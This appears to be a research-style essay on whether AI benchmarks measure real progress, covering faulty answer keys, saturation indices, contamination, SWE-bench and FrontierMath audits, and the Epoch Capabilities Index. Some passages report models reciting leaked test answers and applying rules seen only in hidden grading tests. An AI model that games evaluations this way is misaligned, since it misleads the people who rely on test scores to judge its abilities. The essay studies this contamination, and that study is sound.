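If a perfect test taker were marked wrong on every faulty MMLU question, the ceiling would be about 93.5%. GPT-3.5 scored 23.5 points below that, GPT-4 7.1 points below and o1 about 1.5 points below. With that ceiling, GPT-4 eliminated 70% of GPT-3.5's avoidable errors, and o1 eliminated 79% of GPT-4's. With a ceiling of 100%, the same scores give reductions of 55% and 41%, so progress appears to slow down rather than speed up slightly.

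The true ceiling is probably somewhere in between. A model can be marked correct on a faulty question by guessing, by choosing whichever of two defensible answers is in the key, or by having memorised the wrong key. Gema and colleagues suspect memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. If the ceiling is 96%, GPT-4 eliminated 63% of the remaining avoidable errors and o1 eliminated 58%, so the two steps were about equal.

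In virology, the worst subject, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty. Ten strong models from 2023 and 2024 all scored between 55% and 60% on the virology questions as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Because of the faulty questions, a chart of virology scores would have made every developer look stuck at 60% with plenty of room to improve.

Gema and colleagues also stress how much the rankings changed. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rose from sixteenth place in virology to joint first. But only 43 virology questions were sound, so the whole range of scores, from 86% to 93%, is a difference of three questions. Their evidence that faulty answer keys hide models' ability is much stronger than their evidence for how the models rank.

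In the technical chapter of its *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI warns of much higher error rates in widely used benchmarks, up to 42% for GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. Taken literally, that figure would put the highest achievable score near 58%, yet the best models score close to 100%.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that don't behave as the Rasch model predicts. Models that get one question right should tend to do better on the others too, so a question that strong models fail and weak models pass is suspicious. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. On the worst benchmark, they found that 84% of those 50 were faulty.

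Stanford HAI seems to have read a count of 42 questions out of 50 as 42%, when it is 84%. Its chart also lists 9%, 23% and 31%, which can't be shares of 50 questions because each question is worth two percentage points. Truong's group confirms in a plain-language summary, Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs*, that its own chart shows the number of invalid questions found. Even the corrected 84% would not be an error rate for GSM8K, because the researchers chose those 50 questions for looking wrong.

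The actual error rate is far lower, though sources give different figures. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found about 5% of GSM8K questions invalid, but the labels they use from that audit mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, which is nearly 9%. Stanford University's (2025) announcement of their study applied the figure "one in twenty" to whole benchmarks instead of questions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. When Truong's group checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 failed, roughly 28 of them because of the marking software. For example, the software accepted "$7" as the price of ice cream but rejected "$7.00". Only about two had an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Better marking software fixes the other 28 without changing the test, so two laboratories using different software can face different ceilings on the same questions.

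### How Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tried to find out how many benchmarks have reached this state. They started with 190 benchmarks that appear in 61 documents by major developers and kept those that had recent results and were used in at least five of the documents. They then added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches. They deliberately excluded multimodal tests, so their results apply directly to text. For each of the final 60 benchmarks, 23 researchers recorded properties such as age, size, languages, answer format and known faults, and the analysis uses 14 of these properties.

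Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if nobody can reliably tell its top models apart and their scores are close to its ceiling. If the top models are level but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnant. To measure how level the top models are, they take the highest score, s1, and the fifth highest, s5, and estimate how far chance could have moved each one:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n_eff), where n_eff = n^0.5

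SE is the standard error, s is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. The textbook formula divides by n itself. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root because their benchmarks have anything from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and the largest would otherwise seem to have almost no error. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. The remaining steps compare the gap between the two models with the error in that gap:

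SE of the difference = √(SE(s1)² + SE(s5)²)

R = (s1 − s5) ÷ SE of the difference

S = exp(−R²)

S equals 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top score was 99.2% and the fifth was 98.2%. That difference of five problems gives an S of 0.92.

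### How far the index can be trusted

The square root in n_eff has a large effect on S. The table shows how S changes when only that exponent changes, using a made-up case in which the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90% on the 14,042 questions of MMLU's test set.

| Exponent | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the difference | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
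| 0 | 1 | 40 points | 0.05 | 0.998 | very high |
| 0.5 (the authors' choice) | 118 | 3.7 points | 0.54 | 0.75 | high |
| 1 (the textbook formula) | 14,042 | 0.34 points | 5.9 | almost 0 | very low |

The gap between these two models on MMLU, about 280 questions, can hardly be distinguished from noise using the paper's error estimate, but it is real beyond reasonable doubt using the textbook formula. The textbook formula even slightly overstates the error, because it treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones.

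There is a case for assuming more error than the textbook formula gives, because prompts and marking rules also affect scores, and adding questions doesn't remove that effect. But this kind of error wouldn't shrink with the square root of the number of questions either. The exponent of 0.5 is a compromise, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tested how much this setting matters. When they changed it from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of their five categories. Sorting benchmarks at random into five equal categories would leave about 20% in place. Using the top three models instead of the top five moved about half of the benchmarks to a different category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases, and most moves were to a neighbouring category. The index can therefore show that the leading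 models are closer together on MATH-500 than on Humanity's Last Exam, but the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the setting.

Humanity's Last Exam shows another problem with the scale. The first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions, and S was only 0.22, which the paper describes as strong separation. But R was 1.23, and the paper counts a difference as reliable only if R exceeds 1.96. Under the paper's estimate of the error, even an 11-point lead on this exam could be luck, which is hard to believe.

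The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top models are always close to it. LiveBench, a test whose organisers regularly replace its questions, has an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge looks like stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are therefore those whose top models have similar scores, whether or not those models still have room to improve.

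A high S also doesn't mean that scores have stopped rising. S compares the top five models at one moment, and all five can improve quickly while their scores stay close together. For GPQA Diamond, Akhtar and colleagues list top-five scores from 82.9% to 87.7%, with GPT-5 in second place. Applying their formula to the exam's 198 questions gives an S of about 0.88, which would have counted as highly saturated. The best models now score 96%, so they have eliminated about two thirds of the errors that remained then.

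### What goes with saturation

A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently in Akhtar and colleagues' joint analysis. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to have a higher S.

The effect of test size is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S. In the made-up case above, the same scores of 92% and 90% on a test with a sixteenth as many questions would raise S from 0.75 to 0.93. Small tests do separate models poorly, which is useful to know, but this follows almost directly from the arithmetic.

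Age affects saturation less than the paper's summary suggests. The paper found high or very high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past 24 months and in 54.5% of those older than 60 months, a trend that is not statistically significant on its own. The first figure is more striking, because it means the leading models were already level on more than two fifths of the newest benchmarks.

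Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, but only 4 of their 60 tests were private. A change in the status of just one would shift the share of private tests that are saturated by 25 percentage points. A copy of the paper on a co-author's website lists eight private tests and reaches the same conclusion. Many researchers expect tests with secret questions to last longer because developers can't train on them by accident, and both samples are too small to rule out a large benefit.

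Keeping test questions secret cannot entirely prevent saturation, because models still reach the ceiling once they can do the task. If anything, high scores on secret questions are better evidence of real ability than high scores on public ones.

Some other features that seem to protect tests from saturation made little difference in this sample. Tests that ask for free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests, and these groups were large enough to compare (31 and 28 tests). Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than crowdsourced tests of similar age, but the authors are cautious about this result because age differed so much between the two groups.

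### What a flat curve can show

Scores on a saturated test stay flat whether models stop improving or improve a lot, so a flat curve at the ceiling is not evidence for or against a slowdown. A test that quickly reaches its ceiling shows only that models improved up to that point.

A flat curve on a stagnant test is different because scores still have room to rise. Several years at 60% would be real evidence of slow progress on that task, provided someone had first checked the test for flaws. The virology questions would have failed that check, as would part of SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that some of the automated tests reject working code.

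### Whether replacing tests hides a slowdown

When models saturate a test, researchers usually turn to a harder one, and Stanford HAI reports that tests designed to last for years now saturate within months. But constantly adding new tests could make progress look faster than it is, because attention would always be on the tasks that models are about to get better at.

In a hypothetical example, ten tests each measure a different skill. Models score 10% on each test until an advance raises their score to 90% within a year. Scores make this jump on four tests in the first year and on only two in the second. The average gain across all ten tests falls from 32 points to 16, so progress has halved. But someone who drops each test once models reach 90%, and tracks only a test on which scores are rising, sees an 80-point gain in both years.

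Real tests have some of this bias. Test writers want questions that current models fail, but a test on which every model scores zero for five years can't rank models and attracts little interest, so they have reason to make tests only slightly too hard for the best current models. Humanity's Last Exam added to the bias by filtering out questions that current models could answer. Models got some of the remaining questions wrong by chance, so scores could rise a little without any gain in ability. Developers also choose which results to publish, and OpenAI left SimpleQA out of its tables for GPT-6 Astra. Akhtar and colleagues' sample has a similar bias, because it included tests from developers' documents only if they appeared in at least five of those documents.

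Measuring the bias would require a list of tests chosen in advance, including all those on which scores didn't change. Without such a list, only partial checks are possible.

One way to measure the pace of progress is to stay with a single test, so that switching tests can't affect the result. On GPQA Diamond, which came out in November 2023, ten months before the first reasoning models, scores in log-odds rose about as fast after GPT-5 as before, which doesn't fit a slowdown. However, the later gains rest on few questions, and people keep citing the exam partly because models kept improving on it. People also keep citing MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, partly for that reason. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when it appeared in March 2021, two years before GPT-4, and there was no way to know then that reasoning models would one day solve nearly all of the MATH-500 problems.

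Another way to check for a slowdown is to look at how long new tests last. Going from 10% to 90% on a test is a gain of 4.4 units of log-odds, which takes two years for models that gain 2.2 units a year and four years for models that gain half as much. If progress had slowed sharply, new tests should be lasting longer. The leading models already score about the same on a high share of young tests, which suggests that new tests aren't lasting longer. But tests would also wear out quickly if their writers had started setting the difficulty closer to what the best models can already do, and scores on some of those young tests may have stalled below the ceiling. This evidence therefore points against a slowdown but doesn't rule one out.

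The bias can distort estimates of the average pace of progress across all text tasks, including the many that no popular test covers. Combining benchmarks into one index doesn't remove it, because the index can only include tests that somebody chose to write and run. But the bias can't create the gains on individual tests. Models that used to fail graduate-level chemistry questions now answer nearly all of them correctly, however people chose those questions.

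## Leaked test questions and tests with new questions

A model can answer a chemistry question correctly because it can do the chemistry, or because the question and its answer were in its training data. Researchers call the second case contamination. If newer models have seen more of the test questions than older ones, part of the apparent progress since GPT-4 comes from memorized answers.

### How test questions get into training data

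Much of the leakage of test questions into training data is accidental, because researchers publish benchmarks on the web and developers pretrain models on web text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes. A developer's software may copy the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Datasets for post-training may contain very similar questions. Some developers also add test questions to the training data on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

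Leaving a benchmark's original file out of the training data doesn't keep its questions out. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can enter the training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another model's output. Filters that search for exact wording miss paraphrases and translations, which still help models score higher. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which altered test questions raised scores almost as much as clean examples of the same kind.

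Researchers disagree about whether training on questions that resemble a test's counts as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes it, even if no test question appears in the training data. By that definition, a student who practices on past exam papers has cheated. Such practice does teach a real skill, but the skill may not extend beyond questions of that type.

### How leaks can fake progress or hide it

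Let T be the share of questions a model would get right without any leak, c the share that leaked, and m its accuracy on the leaked ones. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, then:

observed score = (1 − c)T + cm

Suppose models answer 95% of leaked questions correctly. An older model, which has seen none of the test questions, scores 70%. A new model would score 71% on unseen questions, but 20% of the test has leaked to it. It therefore scores 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 95 = 75.8%, and a true gain of one point looks like a gain of almost six.

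A falling share of leaked questions can also hide progress. Suppose true accuracy rises from 70% to 74% while the developer's better filtering cuts the leaked share from 20% to 10%. The older model scores 75% and the new one 76.1%, so a four-point gain looks like about one point. The trend is therefore wrong only if the effect of leaks changes from one model to the next. A constant leaked share c doesn't create false progress, though it makes real gains look slightly smaller.

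The formula also limits how much of a gain in scores leaks can explain. A model with GPT-4's 31% accuracy on GPQA Diamond would score about 55% if it had memorised 35% of the questions perfectly. To reach GPT-6 Astra's 96%, it would need to have memorised about 94% of them.

### Catching a model reciting the test

Researchers have long looked for indirect signs of leaks. They measure whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test, or give it the first half of a question and check whether it can produce the second. Neither sign is conclusive, because the text may be easy to predict even if the model never saw it.

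*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter method for base models, which have been through pretraining only. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then switched off the mechanism that normally stops it after the answer. A base model continues in the same format, so it writes more questions. Some models wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One reproduced a typo, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer.

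The study tested four models on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K, 34.6% of the main GPQA set and 6.9% of MMLU. A DeepSeek model recited 9.1% of HumanEval, less than 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. No model recited any of MATH-500.

To estimate how much the leaks raised scores, the researchers marked every recited question wrong and recalculated the averages. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place to last. The DeepSeek model lost 1.5 points.

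This correction is too harsh because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, mostly because the correction gives no credit for recited questions. The published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it got 99% of the recited questions right and 97% of the others. Either memory added only a few points, or the other questions had leaked too and the model failed to recite them. ERNIE's average without leakage could be anywhere between 68.6% and 85.2%, so its last place reflects the worst case.

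There is less evidence for the title's claim that leaks are accelerating. Testing four companies' base models once can't show a trend. Better evidence comes from comparing two versions of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Terminal-Bench, the test in which agents type commands into a computer. Schaeffer and Räuker found that 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts included rules that appear only in the hidden grading tests, while none of Kimi K3's did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 still applied the rule.

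In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while K3 did so on 1. On a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This example proves little by itself, because music textbooks also give standard ranges. But lucky guesses can't easily explain the whole difference between the versions, and this is a clear case of a newer model having more exposure to a test than its predecessor.

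### Retests with rewritten and newer questions

Researchers can also write new questions and see whether scores fall. GSM8K, the set of primary-school maths problems, was an early target. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's system scored 55% on it five years ago, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 OpenAI's top model could solve its problems easily.

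In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems matching GSM8K in style and difficulty, and kept it private. Some models scored up to about eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both, so leaked questions had not inflated their GSM8K scores much.

Later that year Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. Many models did worse when the numbers changed, though the strongest hardly did. Another version added an irrelevant detail to each question. A problem about counting kiwis might mention that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points and o1-preview's by 17.5. These drops are better evidence of fragile reasoning than of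 leaked questions, since an irrelevant detail can also mislead someone who has never seen the original.

Another approach is to test a model on questions written after its training data ended. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4's performance dropped sharply on medium and hard programming-contest problems from after its cutoff. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, labels contest problems by date for the same purpose. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after its release.

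However, newer problems may simply be harder. MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich that tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. It found that many models scored about 10 to 20 points higher on a well-known 2024 exam than their results on newer contests would predict.

LiveBench keeps changing its questions, so they have little time to leak. No model reached 65% when the test launched in 2024, but Akhtar and colleagues later recorded about 79%. The organisers have made the test harder since its launch, so comparing these scores probably understates the improvement.

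A 2026 retest of programming agents found larger losses. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updated the grading tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. Some of the loss may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder for anyone, and neither experiment used human programmers to check this.

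In these retests, newer models' scores don't consistently drop more or less than older models' scores. In 2024 the most capable models tended to have the smallest drops. Kimi K3.1 is evidence against this pattern, and results from the four base models suggest that a company's data filtering matters more than a model's age. None of the retests follows one company's main models from 2023 to 2026. GPT-4's poor results on new contest problems suggest that leaks had already inflated its old scores. If so, comparisons with those scores may understate later progress in programming.

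### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked problems and faulty tests. The code its problems come from is online, along with the release notes and eventual fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Stanford HAI gave a much higher figure, "nearly 100%", for about the same period.

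OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs each. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the faulty tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed unless it used that name. Other tests checked for extra features. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

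Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without leaked information, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%. The six-point gain would then have removed more than two thirds of the remaining avoidable errors, rather than the apparent quarter. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month gain.

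OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited another fix from only the problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. It did not estimate how many points this added to their scores, so we can't tell from the benchmark's slow final rise whether models were still improving quickly at programming.

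OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, having found fewer leaks there and no model that could recite a complete fix. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

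If the 30% of tasks that were broken had all been unsolvable, no model could have scored 80.3%, so models must have passed some of them. Some had tests so lax that incomplete fixes passed, and models may have guessed the unstated requirements of others. Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would explain only about 30 points of the 57-point rise. The other 27 points would still be a large gain in eight months, though the audit doesn't rule out that leaks contributed to it.

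### FrontierMath and its private questions

Epoch AI had mathematicians write original problems for the FrontierMath benchmark and kept nearly all of them private. Answers are usually numbers or formulas that a program can check. Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist days to solve.

The first and last scores in the table below come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 量子位. GPT-5 Pro's score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro's comes from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the June scores come from its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

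| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | corrected |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
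| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The jump between March and June is partly due to corrections to the test. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI then corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had been unanswerable, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% would have meant solving about 60% of the sound problems. The early scores also came from tests with a tighter limit on how much text a model could process. Evaluators raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

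Neither change can explain most of the rise. Correcting the July 2025 score in the same way would raise it from about 5% to about 8%. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), and it later solved the last problem that no model had solved.

It is harder to establish who had seen the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know an AI company was involved. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it should have been more open. OpenAI has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20.

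GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI had every private problem but not every solution, the model scored 52% when OpenAI had the solution and 42% when it didn't. Neither difference is statistically significant, and with so few withheld problems, the comparison could miss a moderate leak. Claude Fable 5's score of 88% is better evidence against a leak, because Anthropic had no access to the problem set.

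Even when test questions are private, the mathematics needed to answer them may already be published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding and using it is a useful skill, but not the one the author meant to test.

### Olympiad problems

Mathematics olympiads publish new problems every year, so researchers can test models before the solutions spread. The problems require full proofs, which human experts grade. When MathArena tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model less than 5%. Models that did well on contests with short numerical answers often couldn't write a valid proof.

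That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The best public model that MathArena tested on the same problems was still Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 13 points. The public models of mid-2025 were therefore well below what the companies could already do. The gap doesn't measure four months of progress, because the unreleased models probably used far more computing power.

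Because the problems were new, the models couldn't have memorised the solutions, but they could have trained on decades of earlier olympiads, as human contestants do. Olympiad results therefore test whether a model can apply familiar methods to a new problem. Marcus doubts that models can cope with unfamiliar kinds of problem, which these results don't test.

### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved problems offer the strictest protection against leaked answers, because nobody knows the answers yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses such problems as a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős,selected 68 conjectures in August 2026 from those still open, choosing ones he thought especially interesting and difficult. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs whose software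 checks every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports low first scores. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved the same two problems in every repeated attempt, so its lead was probably not luck. With larger budgets and more attempts, it solved three others. Reaching these five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary research. Another Erdős proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in normal mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

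Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The increase is striking, but more people were trying, their budgets are unknown, and the 17 may include problems solved without AI. Published solutions may also enter later models' training data. Epoch AI can correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training cutoff, but the usable test will shrink as more problems are solved.

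Companies' own announcements of solved problems are weaker evidence about the pace of progress. When OpenAI announced ten solutions by Astra in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that Lean had checked the proofs but mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems. Earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI's vice president of science had wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when the model had found solutions already in the literature that Bloom's website didn't list.

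A correct new proof doesn't show that a model has improved on its predecessors, because the older models might also have found it if someone had tried them. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this objection to OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old geometry conjecture. A mathematician later reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public. Knowing that a disproof exists makes it easier to find, but OpenAI's choice of problem may have contributed as much to the discovery as a better model did. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty by giving every model the same problems and budget.

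### Why mathematics may not carry over

Mint explains that mathematics suits current training methods because its answers are right or wrong. There is no automatic way to check whether a legal memo gives good advice or a history essay reads well. Programming is closer to mathematics because tests can check code, but OpenAI's audits show that those tests are often wrong.

Better reasoning can still help with other work, such as finding a contradiction in a contract. But a model can improve greatly at mathematics and science without improving at everything else, as o3-mini's weak factual recall showed. The results on new mathematics problems are strong evidence against a general halt in text-only progress after GPT-4, but they provide little evidence of how much models have improved at writing essays since 2024.

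## Indices that put all models on one scale

No single benchmark can distinguish both among the leading models of 2023 and among those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines benchmarks that each cover part of the period, 41 in total according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two models can be compared even if one was tested only on easy benchmarks and the other only on hard ones, as long as enough other models were tested on both kinds to show how much harder the hard ones are.

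### How the index compares models that took different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method. It adds one element to the Rasch model used earlier to explain benchmark ceilings:

expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The added parameter, the slope a, sets how quickly scores rise as models get better.

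Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve.

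In a made-up example of how the linking works, model X took only an easy test, model Z took only a hard one, and model Y took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Raw ability | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | – | −1 | 130 |
| Y | 73% | 27% | 1 | 150 |
| Z | – | 73% | 3 | 170 |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0. A score of 27% has log-odds of about −1, so X's ability is −1, and by the same reasoning Y's is 1. Y got 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, at 2. Z got 73% on it, so Z's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3.

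The last step is to stretch and shift the scale so that two chosen models get convenient scores. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If X and Y take those values, Z gets 170. The formula also estimates the missing results, so Z should score about 95% on the easy test and X about 5% on the hard one. On the easy test alone, Z would lead Y by only 22 percentage points, although Z is as far above Y in ability as Y is above X.

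The result depends heavily on the slopes. If the hard test's slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put Z at 160, and its lead over Y would halve. Three models are too few to determine which slope is right. Ho and colleagues used around 200 models and 40 benchmarks and estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Even so, the slopes of the newest and hardest tests are probably the least certain, because fewer models have scored in the middle of those tests' range.

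In the current version, Epoch AI calculates a central score and a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues stress that the calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method has no built-in assumption that newer models are better.

### A flat year, then a faster climb

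The table lists some of the models that set a record when they came out, with scores from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
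| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-4 held the top score for 50 weeks, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls its "record run", and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. People who complained in early 2024 that progress had stalled since GPT-4 therefore had a point, at least about the previous year. In the ten months after Claude 3 Opus, the best score rose by 16 points.

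The evidence for a completely flat year is weaker than the central scores suggest. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are so wide that the true change could have been several points in either direction. The result also depends on the starting version of GPT-4. The June 2023 version scored 121.9, more than four points below the March version. Measured from June, the gain to Claude 3 Opus is 4.6 points in eight and a half months, or about 6 points a year.

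To find out when the pace changed, Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the records set between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit bends at 8 April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The later pace is 1.85 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. Because the dataset has only 17 records, Epoch AI also compared the bent line with a single straight line on 2,000 random resamples. After a penalty for its extra complexity, the bent line did better in 80% or 90% of the resamples, depending on the penalty.

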